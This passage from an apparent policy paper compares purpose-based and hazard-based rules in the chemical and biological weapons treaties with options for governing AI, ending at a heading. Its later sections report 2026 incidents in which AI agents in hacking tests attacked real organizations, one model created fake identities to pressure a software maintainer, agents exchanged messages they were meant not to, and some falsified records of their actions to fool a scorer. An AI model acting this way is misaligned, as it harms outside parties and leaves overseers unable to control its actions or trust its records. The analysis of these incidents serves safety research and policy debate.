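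The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article II counts every toxic chemical, and every ingredient of one, as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also fit the permitted purposes. These include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against poison gas. Armies may also hold toxic chemicals for uses that do not depend on their toxicity, such as rocket fuel.

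Whether holding a chemical is legal under the chemical treaty depends largely on what the holder intends. The biological treaty instead makes legality depend on whether a peaceful purpose would justify holding the agent, which a court could in principle decide without knowing the holder's intent. This wording is slightly closer to a hazard-based rule, and the difference could matter when someone makes an organism with good intentions.

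Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention defined chemical weapons by purpose because a list covers only what its writers know about. The Soviet Union had secretly developed a family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, which did not appear on the lists that states agreed in 1993. In March 2018, attackers used one in Salisbury, England, to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. States added these agents to the lists only in 2019, but the poison was already illegal because, under Article II, a nerve agent intended for an assassination is a chemical weapon whether or not it is listed.

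Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention human victims, so it already covers crop diseases and microbes that damage machinery. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) includes agriculture and military equipment among the targets that states need to protect. The Chemical Weapons Convention is narrower because it defines toxic chemicals by their harm to people and animals, which leaves out chemicals that harm only plants.

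A purpose test can also distinguish between two uses of the same object. Police may fire tear gas at rioters, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. In 2024, laboratories working for the OPCW found tear gas in samples from a trench on the front line in Ukraine. Police could lawfully have held the same tear gas for riot control, and a ban on the substance could not have distinguished between the two uses.

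### What a purpose test costs

Governments can use a permitted purpose as a pretext. In October 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic related to fentanyl, which killed more than 120 hostages. Russia treated this as law enforcement, which the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. It was 2021 before the convention's members decided, over Russian opposition, that law enforcement does not include spraying such drugs as an aerosol.

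Governments can also wrongly infer hostile purposes from innocent facts. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, after a soil sample seemed to contain an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Later investigations cast serious doubt on the evidence.

Equipment alone rarely shows whether its purpose is hostile. Article I of the biological treaty also bans equipment designed to use germs for hostile purposes. When Switzerland joined, it reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment this covered, because hardly any equipment serves only that use. The United States objected that states should not make such decisions alone. It thought the ban covered items whose design showed either that they could have no other use or that their makers intended them for hostile use. The ICRC comments that few items would meet either test. James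 Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, recalls that restrictions on breweries were even considered in early efforts at biological arms control, since brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) offers a more general explanation. It argues that dual-use technologies differ in how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and in how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to see a great deal if the uses look alike, and showing them a widely used technology exposes many secrets unrelated to weapons. Agreements are hardest when both problems occur. Biotechnology comes close to this case, and general-purpose AI probably comes closer.

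An AI treaty that copied this criterion would ban any model unless a peaceful purpose justified its type and abilities. A model trained only to design nerve agents would fail, but nearly every general-purpose model would pass, because its developer could point to many peaceful uses. Limiting capability the way the treaties limit quantity would not help much either, because a hospital needs only so much of a toxin, while a developer can always find a peaceful use for a more capable model.

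### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It then gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals but was allowed to keep chlorine, which is used to disinfect drinking water and is not on any of the treaty's lists.

From 2014, helicopters dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns in Syria. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force, partly because only the government had helicopters. OPCW investigators later concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. Any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone intends to poison people with it, so Syria could not defend itself by saying that chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical.

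The general purpose criterion succeeded here as a definition, but it did not prevent the attacks, which were themselves the first clear evidence of what the chlorine was for. Enforcement was also weak. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which examines five international arrangements for lessons about AI, reports that the OPCW suspended Syria's rights and privileges in April 2021 and that Russia's vetoes in the UN Security Council protected Syria from stronger measures. A hazard-based rule would have been just as vulnerable to a veto, and it would also have had to restrict a chemical that cities need for clean water.

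### The schedules

The negotiators knew that inspectors could not check everyone's intentions about every chemical, so they added a second, largely hazard-based layer of rules. Three lists, called schedules, rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry needs them. A company's duties depend on which list a chemical is on and how much of it the company handles. Plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals (most carbon compounds) also have to report, because many of these plants could switch to making weapons.

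| Group | Examples | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that triggers inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no civilian use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Almost any, though research laboratories may make up to 100 g | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: some civilian use | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most |
| Schedule 3: large-scale civilian use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
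| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial solvents | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The treaty also bars any country from holding more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, whatever the purpose. A government that needed two tonnes of sarin to test gas masks would still break the treaty by holding them. A factory that makes only chlorine falls outside this layer, even its last row, because chlorine is an element and not a carbon compound.

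Under Article II, the schedules identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons. An unlisted chemical can therefore still be an illegal weapon, as chlorine was in Syria. This means the lists can be short and somewhat out of date without creating a loophole in the ban, but inspectors seldom look for unlisted chemicals.

### One chemical through the rules

Manufacturers use the solvent thiodiglycol in ballpoint ink and textile dyes, but it is also the classic starting material for mustard gas. In the 1980s a Dutch trader, Frans van Anraat, sold more than a thousand tonnes of it to Iraq, which used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians. In 2005, about two decades after the first sales, a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of Iraq's genocidal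 intent.

Today an ink company that mixes 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year meets the following rules:

1. The general purpose criterion applies first. Making ink is a permitted purpose, so the company may hold as much thiodiglycol as making ink requires.
2. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2. The company handles more than one tonne a year, so its government must declare the site to the OPCW, with the quantities and what they are for. The treaty calls mixing ink "processing", because the thiodiglycol does not turn into another chemical. Turning it into mustard gas would be "consumption".
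3. The company also exceeds ten tonnes, so OPCW inspectors can visit with about two days' notice. They compare the company's records with its stock, look for signs that thiodiglycol has gone elsewhere, and check that the plant is not making any Schedule 1 chemical.
4. The company may not export thiodiglycol to the few countries outside the treaty, apart from some dilute mixtures and consumer goods. A pen is not a problem.
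5. If somebody in the factory makes mustard gas, Schedule 1 applies, and the lack of a permitted purpose makes the product a chemical weapon.

The inspectors check whether the quantities are consistent with an ink business, much as nuclear inspectors check whether any uranium is missing. They don't have to decide whether the managers are honest. Whether the activity is lawful depends on its purpose, but most of the evidence comes from measuring the material.

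The thresholds work better against armies than against terrorists, since a small group would need much less than a tonne. Under the treaty, any member that suspects undeclared activity can request a challenge inspection. Wasil and colleagues explain that the accused state cannot refuse, and that only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection, within 12 hours. Yet no state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared a retaliatory request, or embarrassment if inspectors found nothing. By July 2023, however, OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

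A similar treaty for AI would broadly ban building systems for certain purposes and require declarations and inspections above set levels of computation. The chemical treaty is some evidence that this combination can work across a huge private industry. But its declaration and inspection rules depend on a century of knowledge about which substances kill people, and on chemists needing a suitable starting material to make mustard gas.

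### The biological treaty and the Soviet Union

The Biological Weapons Convention has no schedules of controlled agents, compulsory declarations or inspectors. Since 1987 its members have agreed to submit yearly reports on their laboratories, defence programmes and disease outbreaks, but many do not submit them. The convention's support unit has four staff, compared with about 500 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A state that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

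The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. According to Wasil and colleagues, an organization called Biopreparat employed over 50,000 people between 1973 and 1991, and the programme made large quantities of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus. Biopreparat presented itself as a civilian enterprise that made medicines and vaccines. Western governments learned the full extent of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of Biopreparat's directors, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, another senior official, left for the United States in 1992.

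An earlier sign came in April 1979, when a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a weapons programme and asked for consultations under the treaty in 1980, but it could not send inspectors. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

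The Soviet Union violated the treaty by making anthrax for weapons. Accidentally releasing it was not a separate violation, and the treaty would not have prohibited the same accident at a laboratory doing peaceful work. In 2019, a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made animal vaccines used expired disinfectant, and bacteria escaped in its exhaust. More than 10,000 people caught brucellosis, a disease that can last for months or years. Far more people fell ill than in Sverdlovsk, although brucellosis is much less deadly than anthrax. Because the factory's purpose was peaceful, only Chinese law applied to the accident.

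Wasil and colleagues conclude that the Soviet violations went undetected because there was no verification, and they take this as a warning for AI agreements. That seems right, although inspectors might not have been able to prove the purpose of a programme disguised as a drug industry. Two episodes suggest that they could have come close. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites and saw test chambers and production capacity that their hosts could not plausibly explain. In Iraq, UN inspectors compared imports of growth medium, the food for bacteria, with what hospitals used. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes in 1988, while its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. Inspectors could not account for some 17 tonnes, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents. The case showed that inspectors could use measurements to apply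 the words "in quantities that have no justification". But Iraq had accepted the inspectors' powers after losing a war, and no biological treaty gives anybody such powers.

### The failed protocol and the talks of 2026

From 1995, the treaty's members negotiated a protocol that would have created an inspectorate. A 1997 draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which ran the talks, would have required each state to make declarations to a new organization soon after joining, though the details were still in dispute. The United States rejected the near-final text in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Wasil and colleagues report that the United States was also worried about companies' trade secrets.

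These objections conflict, because more intrusive inspections would catch more cheats but also reveal more about honest companies. Vaynman and Volpe predict that this combination will cause the most trouble.

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group that decides by consensus. Its last scheduled session begins on 7 December 2026. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report by the end of August, but all of it is provisional until they agree on the whole. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the verification section. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls as another deep disagreement. Some countries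 want easier access to biological technology for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse a sale.

Even if states adopted all of the BWC Working Group's proposals, there would be no inspectors soon. The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would have states set up a further group to develop verification measures and report to a conference now due in 2032. The chair has since looked for ways to put some other decisions into effect in 2027. According to a United Nations transcript from August, delegates proposed organizing the further group's agenda around Article I, with separate topics for prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment. Since Article I defines what is prohibited by its purpose, future inspectors would still be checking compliance with a rule about purpose.

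Biological weapons have nonetheless not spread in the way many people feared, and CBW Events gives the convention much of the credit. Another reason, according to Lewis, is that such weapons, though easy to make, are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. Both explanations are plausible, but they have different implications for AI. States might adopt a similar norm for AI. But if they held back mainly because biological weapons were of little use, they would not show the same restraint with AI, which promises great military and commercial advantage.

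### Smallpox in two laboratories

A few biological rules do regulate the hazard itself, and the strictest concerns smallpox. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The following year Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease and died. She worked above a laboratory that studied the virus for peaceful purposes, and how the virus reached her is still disputed.

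The World Health Organization (WHO) had already been asking laboratories to destroy their stocks or send them to a few secure centres, and the Birmingham death made this request more urgent. By 1984 only two declared collections remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. They are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at Vector, an institute in Siberia. WHO teams inspect both, and a WHO committee reviews proposed experiments. No other laboratory is supposed to hold the virus or more than a fifth of its genetic code, even to develop a vaccine.

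The rule on smallpox virus applies regardless of intent, barring careful universities as well as terrorists from holding the virus. It rests on decisions by WHO's members, not on a treaty with penalties. States accepted it because they gave up little. Few laboratories wanted the virus, it had no commercial value, and the vaccine uses a different virus. The two countries with the most to lose kept their stocks, and WHO's members have repeatedly postponed the date for destroying them.

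The rule has also failed in ways that agreement on its text could not have prevented. The Soviet Union produced smallpox for weapons while it was one of the virus's two official guardians. In 2014 a scientist clearing out a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. In 2018 Canadian researchers published an account of how they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. Locking up every sample works less well once people can rebuild the virus from information. A finished AI model is already information, so confining it to two buildings would depend on nobody ever copying it.

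### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011, research teams in the Netherlands and the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know which mutations health officials should watch for. Critics feared that the virus might escape or that somebody else might repeat the work, though nobody suspected the teams themselves of planning an attack.

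The US government has changed its rules several times since then. In 2014 it paused funding for some experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced case-by-case review, and in 2024 it published a broader policy. An executive order of 5 May 2025 required officials to replace that policy within 120 days, but they missed the deadline. The order covers work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and could have significant consequences for society. It ended federal funding for such work in "countries of concern" such as China, and suspended it in the United States until a new policy was ready.

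The order's definition is hazard-based because it depends on what an experiment could produce, so it covers even a scientist who wants to prevent a pandemic. The order also treats foreign laboratories according to nationality, as the American chip rules did. It works mainly through funding, so a privately funded laboratory can continue unless some other law applies. No international treaty sets comparable limits.

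Regulators have to predict an experiment's results before it is done. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had modified the mousepox virus to try to make mice infertile, and had unexpectedly created a strain that killed even many vaccinated mice. Regulators could not have identified the danger from the researchers' purpose or from a reasonable forecast. A broad definition of dangerous research covers more such experiments but also stops more useful work. After the 2025 order, the National Institutes of Health suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis, and many of the affected scientists disputed that their work was dangerous. Regulators face a similar problem when a developer is about to train a more capable AI model, because developers learn what the model can do by training it.

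### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, would be made entirely of them.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants without much resistance. The scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try, and funders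 not to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. They did not consider built-in biological safeguards sufficient.

Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project. The signatories did not accuse anyone of bad intentions, and their warning would apply equally to a company that wanted to use mirror bacteria to make long-lasting medicines. Of all the biological examples, this is the closest to a ban on superintelligence. Scientists are asking everyone not to make something that does not exist, because a single release might be irreversible.

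Refraining from mirror life means giving up much less, however. Only a few laboratories have the skills to pursue it, and the main expected benefit, medicines that the body breaks down slowly, comes from mirror molecules that chemists can make without a living cell. The signatories wanted that research to continue. Other scientists doubt that the danger is so great or so near, and much of the debate is now about at what point research should stop. A mirror-image ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would help to make drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Scher and colleagues face the same problem when they try to separate specialized AI research from general advances.

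No treaty mentions mirror bacteria. A government could argue that the Biological Weapons Convention already bans them, since no peaceful purpose could justify a type of organism that might be unstoppable. The wording of Article I strengthens this argument because it refers to justification rather than intention. But a state that wanted the bacteria for medicine would say that its purpose was peaceful, and the convention has no inspectors to check its laboratory.

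## Does AI cause serious harm without a malicious user?

Nobody at the Lanzhou vaccine factory intended to make people ill, and the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria were worried about well-meaning laboratories, including their own. Whether AI is also dangerous without malicious intent is largely a factual question. One test is to ask whether each harmful incident would still have happened if nobody involved had meant any harm. If so, a rule against malicious purposes could not have prevented it.

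In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. A British government institute disclosed that models it was testing had targeted strangers on the internet. Criminals also used AI much more that autumn, so there is recent evidence on both sides.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest incident happened at Hugging Face. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to measure how well its models could hack. The agents worked on exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out other methods. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the practice programs could not be broken into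 through the specified flaw because of a mistake in the benchmark.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of what followed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face and ran their own code on its servers.

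The agents' written reasoning suggests that they attacked a real company mainly to look for clues about how the exercise was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined anyway. At least one refused, on the grounds that the activity was malicious. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, running without its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

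Removing every ill-intentioned person would not have prevented the attack. The agents came closest to having a guilty mind, since they described the attack as wrong and carried on. But a court cannot punish a program, so an intent-based rule has to apply to the people responsible for the agents, and none of them intended the attack.

METR's inquiry had tight limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact anything that was not public. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also admitted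 they were aware that how they conducted the inquiry might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. These limits cast little doubt on the basic facts, which embarrass OpenAI, but they are a reason to be cautious about the agents' motives.

### A government test that reached strangers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government and is clearly not a malicious user. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, it ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such behaviour in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about a fifth.

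In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing harm and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers to find out what the models could do at their most capable. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. This error does not fully explain the behaviour, because an agent also went outside the exercise in some runs where it had everything needed to solve the exercise within the rules.

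Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it was simply confused about where the exercise ended, clearer labelling would fix the problem. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of earlier work that the model reads when it resumes a long task. They made up to 16 edits, which indicated in various ways that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where it could do no damage. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would be harmful.

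After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run, so the information about the victim made no measurable difference to whether it attacked. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found no equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real. For example, the model treated a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use these assistants too. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing the task too strongly, but they say their evidence is indirect.

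They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1%, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated. All the scenarios were hacking exercises, so the rates do not apply to ordinary office work.

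### Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures

After the Hugging Face break-in became public, Anthropic searched its own records, eventually scanning about 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents involving four models and seven runs. All four took place in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

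The outcomes were more serious than in AISI's tests:

- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
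- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped once it recognized that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran the episode, the model usually kept going.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents disclosed in July as closer to operational failures, in which the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had come to think that its models had interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless about possible harm. In Anthropic's own re-runs, clearer evidence that the internet was real did not much change what Mythos 5 did, although the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. This result is somewhat more reassuring than AISI's, and the difference may come from how each team worded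 its edits.

Meta's case is less well documented. CBS News reported the disclosure in August in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Moon (2026) reports in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* that the company blamed an error by its evaluation partner. If so, it was the same kind of mistake as in Anthropic's exercises, and again nobody intended to harm the victim.

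### Crime and propaganda

Misuse requires a malicious user by definition. Fraud, for example, requires someone who intends to deceive. The important questions are how much misuse occurs and whether hazard-based or intent-based rules would cover it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of these are thought to involve AI. These intrusions had real victims and far outnumber the incidents in companies' tests.

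The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of those it had seen. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for focusing defences on the targets of attacks. The attackers mostly combined automated tools with cheap open models or bought illicitly resold access. A treaty that limited only the largest training runs would not have covered the cheap models. Criminal law covers all the attackers, but police must first find them, often in another country.

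Propaganda is an even clearer case for judging by intent. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind two influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, but the operators' AI-written social media comments attracted little attention. An inspector testing the model could not have identified either campaign, because writing a convincing news article is an ordinary ability. The centre's local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for, so not everyone involved had bad intentions.

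### Help with biological weapons

The most serious misuse that people fear has not happened, so researchers have to estimate the risk by experiment. They give some beginners access to AI models, give others only the internet, and compare how the two groups do on relevant tasks.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave beginners eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). The researchers had expert scores for four of the sets, and beginners with AI did better than the experts on three of them. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the companies' protections.

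*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 beginners attempted five laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic code. Among participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. That is about four or five people in each group, far too few to show a difference either way. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means that AI was a hindrance.

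The two results are compatible if the hard part of making a weapon is manual skill, which a chatbot cannot easily teach. Aum Shinrikyo's members had money and some scientific training, and still made poor-quality sarin. But the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date, and its participants were beginners. Someone with laboratory experience who lacked one piece of specialized knowledge might gain much more from a model. Neither study dealt with chemical weapons.

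A biological attack requires someone who intends harm, but one such person may be enough, and nobody can remove them all. A hazard-based rule, such as Hendrycks and colleagues' limit on publishing model weights, may therefore be the better remedy even when the harm comes from malice.

### Were the companies merely careless?

A sceptic can accept the accounts of the summer's incidents and still think they prove little. All of them happened in hacking exercises, where people had told the models to attack something and the models attacked the wrong target. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the behaviour in AISI's tests unsurprising given open internet access and disabled classifiers. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and calculates that the classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.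 Its searches found only seven runs of this kind among hundreds of millions of transcripts, though in most of those transcripts the model probably had no way to reach an outsider.

The known damage was also limited. One company lost records, a few others had intruders in their systems, and there are no reports of injuries. On current evidence, people who misuse AI do considerably more harm than AI that misbehaves on its own.

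In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, said the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he added, although he thought AISI's experiment was otherwise reasonable practice. Heidy Khlaaf made a similar criticism of OpenAI's engineering. If they are right, any competent developer could have avoided these incidents with existing methods.

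Carelessness probably explains the incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, but that does not support rules aimed at malicious actors. A law requiring reasonable care would have applied to all four organizations, while a law against malice would have applied to none. The incidents show that somebody has to set and enforce a standard of care before harm occurs. They do not by themselves show that states must control the technology, because a law requiring reasonable care regulates conduct.

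They also make it harder to tell which developers are careful. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, and AISI exists to find dangerous behaviour before the public encounters it. AISI said it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. A conscientious organization can still make this mistake, because the same precautions become inadequate as models improve.

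Companies and institutes have to switch protections off to find out what a model can do, so the most capable systems will regularly run without them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that no customer could use, so a rule on how people use released products would not have applied to them. Protections can also fail for the same reason as the model. A new monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation.

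Newer models did better in the replays. In Anthropic's reconstruction of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This could mean developers are learning to correct the problem. But newer Anthropic models also recognize more often that they are being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement in their own experiments came from this recognition.

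### From these incidents to superintelligence

The incidents support the first premise of Scher and colleagues' case for a ban, that developers cannot reliably give a model the goals they want. OpenAI told its agents which method to use, but hundreds of them attacked another company. Mythos 5 could write that an attack would harm a real person and then carry out the attack, so teaching a model to recognize harm does not ensure that it will avoid causing harm. Anthropic searched its training data but could not find a single root cause.

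However, the incidents do not show that the problem cannot be solved. In AISI's scenarios, the attack rate rose from 0% to 7% to 32% over three successive OpenAI models, while Anthropic's rate fell from 60% with Mythos 5 to 1% or less with the models that followed. If Anthropic's decline is real, alignment may be feasible, though it may take a lot of work.

The incidents give much less support to the premise that a misaligned system would be catastrophic. All these agents were working on the exercises people had given them, or on getting a better score. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents. Hugging Face cut the intruders off, OpenAI deactivated the research model, and nothing that happened resembled a permanent seizure of power.

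Some of what OpenAI's agents did would matter more in a stronger system. They cooperated on a scale nobody had planned, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own results because the information would help the other agents. They also worked on falsifying the records of their actions. METR found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations were all small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. But successful tampering would be hard to detect, and METR could not rule it out. People who expect to catch dangerous behaviour early, as Kapoor and Narayanan do, rely on such records.

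One of the investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Kapoor and Narayanan found the same event more reassuring. The two sides disagree about future models, but both would expect the failures of 2026 models to be survivable, so the absence of a catastrophe cannot settle the disagreement.

Experts are divided in much the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February, before most of these incidents came to light. It groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, and does not rank them. It cites malicious use that was already happening, including by criminals and state-linked hackers working with AI. It also notes that several companies added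 protections in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help beginners make biological weapons. It judges that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working for long periods without supervision, and reports that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

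## Can dangerous AI be defined and checked without judging purpose?

A treaty to prevent loss of control of AI systems would need a trigger that inspectors could measure without asking what the developer wanted. Nuclear inspectors, for example, weigh plutonium and measure the percentage of uranium-235. The two main candidates for AI are the amount of computation used to train a model and the model's results in tests of dangerous abilities.

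### Counting operations

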